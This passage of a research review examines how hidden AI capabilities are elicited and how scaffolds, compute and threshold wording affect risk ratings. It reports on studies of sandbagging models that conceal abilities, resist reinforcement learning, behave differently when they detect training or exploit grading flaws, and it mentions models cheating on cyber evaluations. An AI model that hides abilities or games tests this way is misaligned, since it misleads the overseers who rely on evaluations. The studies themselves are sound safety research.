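Poor examples were much less effective. Given solutions from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often fell well short of its own full ability, however many examples the researchers added. They pointed out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem is likely to get worse as models become more capable than the experts who would write the examples.

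The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works without solved examples as long as there is a way to recognise good answers. It was often effective, but it needed some successes to start from. A locked model that imitated a very weak mathematician almost never produced a correct solution, so training had little to strengthen.

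The models were small, and the researchers had hidden the abilities by fine-tuning, which may be easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in practice. In a toy experiment, unlocking the hidden abilities took two to four times as much data when models had learned the password rule from the start of training.

A year later, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on password-locked models. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective. A more recent experiment on the same types of model had less clear-cut results. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, in which training disrupts the model's internal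 processing when the password is missing. Each type had a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each method.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
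| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Including five examples in the prompt recovered far more of the password-locked models' abilities than fine-tuning did, the reverse of what the earlier work would suggest. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which looks for attention heads (components that pass information between different parts of a text) whose connections with related heads weaken when the model underperforms. It then trains small adjustments to only those heads.

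Niyigaba and colleagues also instructed ordinary models to do badly. On a multiple-choice exam, including five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27 to 73 percent but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24 to 16 percent. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's score to 68 percent. A tester who tried only the method that worked on Qwen would have badly underestimated Mistral. These results are a good reason to try several methods on each model, even when one method has a strong record on other models.

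### When testers don't know what is hidden

In those experiments, the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. Real testers don't know whether a model is hiding an ability, and they may see a score rise for ordinary reasons. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem more realistic in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (concealed an ability during a test), and another team had to identify which ones.

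One of the two, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools was indented with the usual four spaces rather than two.

The testers spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Prompting misled them because even irrelevant prompts improved some of the honest models, sometimes by more than any prompt improved Cedar.

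The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct solution from the relevant test revealed that Cedar was sandbagging, but the testers still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training the models not to refuse recovered no hidden ability from either sandbagger, since neither was openly refusing. A model that has stopped refusing in a company's tests may therefore still be giving weaker answers than it could.

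The training that revealed hidden abilities also raised the scores of some honest models, one of which gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Oak gained far more than the 13 points that its password unlocked, so the training had probably taught it something as well. This matters less to a company assigning a capability level than it did to the testers in the game. The company needs to know what an attacker could get from the model, and an attacker who can fine-tune it gets the higher-scoring model whether or not the original was hiding anything.

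### Models that resist training

Reinforcement learning has a particular weakness here because the model produces its own training data. If every attempt at a task fails in the same way, all the attempts score the same, and training has no better behavior to reinforce. Jang and colleagues trained models to exploit this weakness by avoiding successful actions on selected biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models resisted reinforcement learning meant to recover these abilities, but still performed normally on other tasks.

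Fine-tuning on examples of good work quickly recovered the abilities. Monitoring the models' actions or written reasoning could also reveal that they were holding back. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason about holding back in this way if they learn enough about their training. But the models were more able to make such plans than inclined to act on them, so the experiment is better evidence that reinforcement learning has a weakness than that current models habitually hold back.

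Examples of good work may not exist for the hardest tasks. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested whether weaker models could provide examples and grade the answers. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit flaws in the grading. Fine-tuning alone was enough when the supervising model was moderately weaker, but not when it was much weaker. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked reliably, because fine-tuning broke the pattern of underperforming and reinforcement learning could then build on better attempts. The combination failed if the model could tell training from ordinary use, since it could then do well in training and underperform again afterwards.

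Fine-tuning on correct examples worked best overall in these studies, though the results for the password-locked Mistral models show that it can fail. The studies can't measure how often ordinary models hide abilities, because the researchers built the underperformance in. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that their method checks whether testers can find an ability that some prompt would already bring out, so it may reveal little about the harm a model could do once someone gives it better tools or further training, which can add new abilities.

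## How much scaffolds, tools and compute add after training

Researchers measure gains after training by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing its tools, prompts or compute budget. The first competent scaffold often improves performance by a very large amount, while further work on the scaffold usually adds much less. Adding compute can keep improving results for longer, especially on tasks such as hacking, where the model can check whether it has succeeded.

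### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, because ten extra points may be easy to get on one and very hard on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, and calls this the compute-equivalent gain. It resembles effective compute, but applies to a single technique on a single test.

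The compute-equivalent gain of a method is how many times as much training compute it would take to reach the same score without the method. For example, suppose a new prompting method raises a model's score on a test from 40 to 50 percent. If training a model to score 50 percent without the method would take five times as much compute as the original model, the gain is 5.

One experiment in the survey tested two versions of GPT-3, with about 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, on mathematical word problems. Researchers fine-tuned a copy of the smaller model to judge whether a solution was correct. The smaller model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that the copy rated highest. It beat the larger model, which had been fine-tuned on correct answers but had no judge. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to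 train, so the method improved the smaller model by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the judge took only about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but producing each answer then took about 200 times as much compute as before.

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. By the survey's estimate, GPT-4 used roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, so a cheap technique could improve performance about as much as a new generation of model on a test that suits it. In one case, GPT-3.5 in an elaborate agent scaffold wrote short programs better than GPT-4 did with a basic prompt.

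Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published results, without running experiments of their own, and had little confidence in any individual estimate. The gains also varied a great deal from test to test. Toolformer, a model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, improved on factual and mathematical questions by as much as if it had been trained with more than 20 times the compute, but it gained nothing on translation. For a model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and took a majority vote among its own answers, one estimation method put the gain on a mathematics test at 1.2 million times the training compute. The survey called some of these estimates implausibly high. If bigger models barely improve on a test, even a modest improvement looks equivalent to a vast increase in training compute.

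The measure works worst for scaffolds. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web, however much compute went into its training, so there is often no C′ to estimate, and Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many of the scaffolds they discussed. Several of their other techniques, such as training on human instructions and reasoning step by step, are now standard in commercial models, so they can't be added again. I would not apply a factor of 5 or 20 to a model released in 2026.

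### A weak baseline

The largest gains tend to come from experiments where the original testers gave the model very little support. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in short programs. The model saw the whole program and had to reply with an input that would exploit or crash it, without writing out any reasoning. Meta found that all the models did poorly and concluded that, in their current form, they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

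Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which let a model reason, look through the code, run Python scripts, inspect the program in a debugger and check automatically whether an attack had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "buffer overflow" tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tasks.

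These figures compare one attempt under Meta's prompt with as many as 20 attempts under Naptime. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's prompt 20 times, so the effect of the scaffold can be separated from that of repetition. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores. The second row uses a corrected version of the memory corruption tasks, because many of the original programs could be crashed easily in ways Meta had not intended. It also uses software that detects memory errors more reliably.

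| Tasks | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tasks, the scaffold accounted for most of the gain. On the corrected memory tasks, one attempt with Naptime did no better than 20 with Meta's prompt. The fairest measure of the scaffold's contribution there is probably the rise from 0.32 to 0.55, which is large but much smaller than the headline result.

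Some of the difference reflects a weak baseline, in which the model was not allowed to reason or to run the program it was attacking. Few attackers would impose those limits. But Meta had drawn a reassuring conclusion from that set-up, and a company that tested its model the same way could have assigned it too low a capability level. Glazunov and Brand were cautious about Naptime and thought the tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter much to a security researcher's daily work, because in real software it is often hard to know where to look.

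### Tuning, contamination and saturation

A few months later, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, got similarly large gains from much simpler agents. It used InterCode-CTF, a collection of high-school-level "capture the flag" exercises in which the model solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best agent solved 81 of 85 exercises, or 95 percent. Earlier studies had reported 29, 40 and 72 percent.

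The earlier studies are a poor baseline, though, since they used different models and sets of exercises. The 29 percent was for Google's Gemini 1.0, while Palisade's best agent combined OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Palisade also left out 15 exercises that its agents could not fairly attempt, mostly because they relied on unavailable web pages. The 72 percent was out of all 100 exercises, and would be as high as 85 percent if all the successes were among the 85 that Palisade kept.

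Palisade's own runs of GPT-4o are a better comparison. With a basic scaffold, the model solved 26 of the 85 exercises when given one attempt at each, and 43 when given ten. With the improved scaffold, and with GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 when given five. The improvements were ordinary ones, in that the model reasoned before each action, made a plan partway through, saw its full history, had 30 turns instead of 10 and could use more of the standard security tools. No single change explains the result, since the best agent still solved 78 exercises without the planning step and 78 without the extra software packages.

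Over several weeks, Turtayev and colleagues read the agent's logs and fixed what went wrong. For example, they installed the packages that the model had tried to use. Each fix was reasonable, but they measured the agent on the same 85 exercises, so some of the gain may be specific to those exercises.

Turtayev and colleagues also suspected that some of the exercises were in the training data, so the models might have seen the answers, but they still thought the improvement was real. An early agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes got stuck and submitted the answer to a different exercise. When they asked an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those exercises looked easy enough to solve in a turn or two, but the other two were harder to explain. Such contamination would help the basic agent too, but a scaffold that allows more turns and attempts also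 gives a model more chances to recall an answer.

A score of 95 percent also left little room to measure gains from a better scaffold. Turtayev and colleagues tried Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of attack and keeps the most promising, and it did no better than the simpler agent. Because only four exercises were unsolved, that result is little evidence of whether the method would help on harder targets.

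Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench leaves no room to measure later improvement, but the model scored 39.0 percent on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A company checking whether a scaffold has made the model more dangerous would learn much more from the rebuilt version.

Cheating can also inflate gains. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. More tools and time may give a model more ways to reach the right answer without doing the task, so testers who compare scaffolds have to check what the models did as well as count their successes.

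### Elaborate scaffolds that added little

Gains shrink when the baseline is already competent. In a study of post-training enhancements, METR (2024) tested GPT-4 agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering difficult questions. METR had used none of these tasks to develop the agents.

With a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved about 5 percent of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30 percent with the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model, which it had trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score to 38 percent.

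The last gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been from roughly zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once the developer has trained it well for this kind of work. It also expected substantial further improvement to be possible. It had tried only some of the obvious techniques, could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited public service, and had not chosen the tasks to represent dangerous abilities.

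A more complicated scaffold can lower performance. METR adapted two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic agent with the same model. An outsider who reports a big improvement over either one may only have matched what a careful tester would already have achieved.

The best recent comparison found an even smaller gain from scaffolds. METR (2026) compared models' time horizons in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, with their time horizons in the general-purpose scaffolds METR normally uses in tests. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert four hours (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

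In METR's ReAct scaffold, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In its Triframe scaffold, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. METR ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. To see how much the results depended on the choice of tasks, it repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks and recalculated the horizons.

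Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, about the rate expected if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, so Codex may have been slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR also saw no major improvement in its earlier checks with other models.

The transcripts suggest why the extensive engineering in these products made little difference. Programmers mostly use them interactively and correct them along the way, but METR's agents had to work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was there to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made a plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

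The test could easily have missed a modest gain. In a separate note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, but a scaffold that lengthened the horizon by a fifth might still go unnoticed. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than the version specialised for Codex. The test's author thought the specialised version might do better, but doubted it would more than double the horizon.

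Newer models can also make an old scaffold unnecessary. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in plain ReAct, although GPT-5 still does better in Triframe. Palisade's simple agents did well without the special interactive tools behind the earlier score of 72 percent. They did benefit from a GPT-4o feature, built by the developer, that makes the model write commands in a fixed format. Scaffolds used to pick commands out of the model's text instead, and when the researchers switched to that older method, the number of solved exercises fell from 81 to 73.

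### Larger computing budgets

Adding computing power takes less ingenuity than designing a new scaffold, and an attacker can buy it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much a small compute budget could add without help from human experts or a stronger model. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an openly available model that anyone can modify, on 36 InterCode-CTF exercises and kept another 54 for practice.

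The basic agent solved 58 percent of the 36 exercises in a single attempt. With eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, the researchers raised this to at least 81 percent, or about eight more exercises, a relative gain of more than 40 percent. The computing time cost less than $36.

They tried five ways to spend the money:

- making more attempts at each exercise
- allowing more actions within an attempt
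- having the model read a failed attempt and write itself a better prompt for the next
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful practice runs
- having the model redesign its own scaffold

To measure the effect of more attempts, they ran each exercise 12 times and calculated the chance that a smaller group of those runs would include at least one success. For example, if 3 of the 12 runs succeed, there are 792 ways to choose 5 runs, and 126 of them contain only failures. The chance that 5 randomly chosen runs include a success is therefore 1 − 126/792, or about 84 percent.

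Rewriting the prompt after each failure helped most, more than simply trying again. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful practice runs also helped, but too much fine-tuning made the model's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of retrying. More attempts and more actions brought diminishing returns, partly because the agent tended to get stuck repeating the same command.

Most of the gains that took little compute depend on being able to retry. An attacker with only one chance has to improve the agent beforehand by fine-tuning it or redesigning its scaffold, and those methods took more compute in this study. The 40 percent figure also compares several attempts with a baseline of one. It is a fair estimate of what an attacker who can retry would gain, but much of that gain comes from the extra attempts rather than from a more capable agent.

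More recent work has used far larger budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that testers needed to allow recent models many more tokens to see what they could do. A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended this work to other fields. The institute raised each model's budget step by step and tracked the results.

AISI used its collection of short cyber tasks to measure the length of task that a model could complete 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. About 8 percent of the tasks had no successful run below 10 million tokens. These gains required no new scaffold or change to the weights. Testing only up to 2.5 million tokens would have made the models appear much less capable.

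A low token limit reduces performance most on the hardest tasks. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI built a cyber range (a practice network for simulated attacks) called The Last Ones, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

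The same increase in compute also raised newer models' scores more than older models' scores. A fixed compute limit can therefore understate models' capabilities more as they improve. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, progress over the previous year looked about 60 percent steeper.

Still, more compute does little on some tasks. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that compute helps most where a model can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

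In its comparison of scaffolds, METR also raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. This is compatible with AISI's results, since the model was older, the tasks were different and 8 million tokens was already more than three times AISI's lowest limit. But testers can't assume a fixed return on extra compute, so they have to keep raising each model's budget until its score levels off.

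### A new scaffold or a new model

New models have recently brought larger jumps than any scaffold in these studies. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

By December, AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network, but Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke in during every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before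 an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. Eleven successes in a row are good evidence of a true success rate above about 76 percent, because a model with that rate would succeed 11 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The error makes it harder to say how well Astra would do against the network as designed. It matters less for the comparison with Sol, as long as Sol had the same extra access.

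Other tests also show a large difference between the two generations. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses the FrontierCyber benchmark to see whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

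METR's 2024 study allows a more direct comparison because it measured both kinds of improvement on the same tasks. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold raised the score by roughly 25 points, about as much as OpenAI's post-training had. METR's own work on the scaffold added 8 points. This pattern fits AISI's view, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working unaided.

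But one can't always divide a gain neatly between the model and the scaffold. Naptime's results on the buffer overflow tasks are a good example. These are the scores after 20 attempts:

| Model | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With Meta's prompt, the newer model did hardly any better than the older one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Naptime hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo either, so nearly all of the gain in the table came from combining the newer model with the scaffold. But the prompt was probably part of why GPT-3.5 Turbo did poorly, since it did not mention that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying this, Gemini 1.5 Flash, another of the smaller models, improved from 0.26 to 0.72, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly. A tester could have dismissed Naptime as useless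 after trying it only on GPT-3.5 Turbo with the original prompt, or seen no new cause for concern after comparing the two models only with Meta's prompt.

For the same reason, Sol's failures on Zero Energy do not prove that it can't succeed. Some models that failed The Last Ones on a small budget could complete it on a larger one, and AISI was comparing models, not searching for the scaffold that would get the most out of Sol. The results make it very likely that Astra's weights account for most of the difference under AISI's conditions. Finding out how far a better scaffold could close the gap would require building one for Sol and running the range again.

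## How the wording of a threshold decides the result

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than High for cybersecurity. If someone built that scaffold and Sol then broke into Zero Energy, OpenAI might have to rate it Critical, depending on how it defined Critical. A definition written with new models in mind may not make clear whether an old model with new software around it qualifies.

### What a definition has to settle

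"Can help people make biological weapons" is too loose to serve as a threshold, since a good library can also help a little. Before anyone can tell whether a later improvement has taken a model past the line, the definition has to settle:

- whether it describes the bare model or the model with tools
- who is using it
- how much money, time and computing power they have
- what the result is compared with
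- how much help is enough
- whether ability that the developer expects, but has not yet seen, counts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The table lists both alongside OpenAI's definition of Critical for cybersecurity.

| | OpenAI, Critical for cybersecurity | Anthropic, known weapons | Anthropic, novel weapons |
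|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system | Model with tools | "AI systems" | Model in the hands of a team |
| User | Nobody, beyond setting a goal | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Team with support from recent PhDs of leading programmes |
| Resources | Not stated | Not stated | Millions of dollars, for example |
| Comparison | None | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
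| Amount of help | Does the whole job | "Significantly help" | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
| Expected ability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's definition refers to a "tool-augmented" model, so gains from a scaffold count. They almost have to, since a bare model can't exploit anything. The definition also sets no spending limit, so if a model needs 20 times the usual token budget to find unknown flaws in hardened systems, the result still counts. Human help does not count. If a scaffold works only because a security expert reads the output every hour and picks the best lead, the model has not done the job "without human intervention", no matter how much damage the model and the expert could do together.

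Even if Sol succeeded, the result would be hard to classify, because one practice network is not "many" critical systems. Sol might instead qualify under the part of the definition that covers new kinds of attack, but someone at OpenAI would have to decide whether the attack was new.

Anthropic's threshold on known weapons depends mostly on who the user is. A scaffold that takes a programmer and a virologist to operate is little help to a person with an undergraduate degree. If someone later packages the same scaffold so that this person can use it, the model may cross the threshold, even though its weights and its best possible performance have not changed.

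That threshold also has no stated baseline. If the comparison is with everything a person can find today, including other companies' models, then any one model adds less help as those models improve, and it could drop below the threshold without changing. Anthropic avoided this in its threshold for novel weapons by fixing the baseline at the AI models of 2023.

The threshold for novel weapons probably also covers some scaffolds that nobody has built yet. It concerns what a well-resourced team "could, using the model, accomplish", and a team with millions of dollars can pay engineers to build software around a model. A tester who follows the wording therefore has to estimate what such engineers would achieve, as well as test the model in the company's own scaffold.

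### From "help" to "substitute"

The novel weapons threshold also shows how a revision can change the result for the same model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold to match the danger it had in mind more closely. A model now meets it only if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. With the model's help, the team must be able to complete the whole process, from designing the chemical or biological agent to dispersing it, without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise have needed, one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts.

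A scaffold that connects a model to design software might save such a team six months of work but still leave it needing a specialist for the hardest step. That is significant help, so it could have counted under the old wording, but it doesn't count under the new one. Other parts of the definition became looser. The harm now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, where before it had to be far greater, so the threshold now covers some weapons it used to exclude.

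This has already mattered in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, noted that the models might give significant help and still not meet the threshold as newly worded, and that they had become too capable for many of the tests. Two weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model met the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It held that view "with some uncertainty".

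The new wording may well describe the danger better, because a team that lacks the one expert it needs may never produce a weapon. But models would probably have met the "significantly help" threshold earlier, and a developer that waits until a model can fully substitute for that expert has less time to prepare. For models past the novel threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to work with policymakers on early detection.

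### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research more often than any other threshold. The company worries about models that can do this research because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, perhaps before anyone has prepared for it.

Anthropic's first policy had no threshold for AI research. It did have one for models that could copy themselves and keep operating unaided. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded that threshold to a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards, because it had come to believe that the abilities it first described did not call for ASL-3. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one was the ability to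 dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

Both thresholds were still in force under version 2.2. Anthropic had used 2-to-8-hour software tasks as a shortcut for ruling both out. Once models could do those tasks, staff had to judge whether a model could do a junior researcher's whole job, which is a much vaguer question. A junior researcher has colleagues to ask and months to learn how the company's software works. It is unclear how much of this a scaffold should supply, or how long testers should spend improving the scaffold before they conclude that the model can't do the job.

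On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying only on those assessments, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Version 2.2 would have required a documented case about misalignment for a model past the threshold. The report supplied much of the same material without settling whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold.

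By then the models had become too capable for Anthropic's automated tests, and according to METR the company's case in its February Risk Report rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

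Version 3.0 took effect two weeks after the announcement on Opus 4.6, and it had replaced the entry-level test by the time METR's review appeared. Under the new version, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which is much more demanding than doing a junior employee's job. The new policy still addressed the main concern behind the old threshold, because it had a separate threshold for sabotage in high-stakes settings that applies as soon as serious sabotage is plausible. The timing could still lead readers to suspect that Anthropic dropped the test because a model was about to meet it.

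Readers soon found that the new phrase could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it meant the pace of improvement. The two can differ greatly because a researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, and may get results only slightly sooner.

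Since version 3.1 there have been two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic counts a doubling that it can "observe or expect", provided that a substantial part of it plausibly comes from automating research or engineering.

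### What a doubling means

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute. In its example of a normal year, developers use three times the computing power three times as efficiently, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, increasing effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9).

If computing power still only triples in a year, training has to become 27 times as efficient to reach an 81-fold gain, since 81 ÷ 3 = 27. That is three normal years of efficiency improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year. AI tools can improve training methods much more easily than they can build data centres, so they have to triple the pace of efficiency improvement to double the pace of overall progress.

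If progress runs at r times the normal rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 9ʳ in a year. Progress at 1.5 times the normal rate gives 27-fold growth, and 1.9 times gives about 65-fold.

Anthropic added another comparison in version 3.4, in July 2026. The rate must now be double both the rate the company would expect without AI's help and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". The table applies both versions to invented cases, starting from the ninefold normal year.

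| What happens in a year | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers become twice as productive, and growth rises from 9-fold to 15-fold | Not met | Not met |
| Growth would have slowed to 3-fold, but AI keeps it at 9-fold | Arguably met | Not met |
| AI raises growth from 9-fold to 81-fold | Met, if it could lead to more acceleration | Met, if more acceleration is likely |
| Spending on chips raises growth to 81-fold, and AI adds little | Not met | Not met |

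The second row is the case that prompted the revision. Ninefold growth is double the rate of threefold growth, since 3 × 3 = 9, so AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been without it. But the observed pace has not changed. Anthropic decided that this case should not count, because the trend might just continue at the same pace. It said it meant the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

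The argument is reasonable, but a model in the second row is still an extremely useful researcher. If spending on computing power later recovered, progress would jump.

A scaffold can help meet this threshold without anyone testing the scaffold. If Anthropic's staff build better software around an existing model and their research speeds up, the gain shows up in the pace of progress. But the threshold is then no longer about any particular model, which caused a good deal of confusion in November 2026.

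### November 2026

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

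After reading both versions, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Using the private version's numbers, METR worked out that one leading indicator put the speed-up at a factor of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

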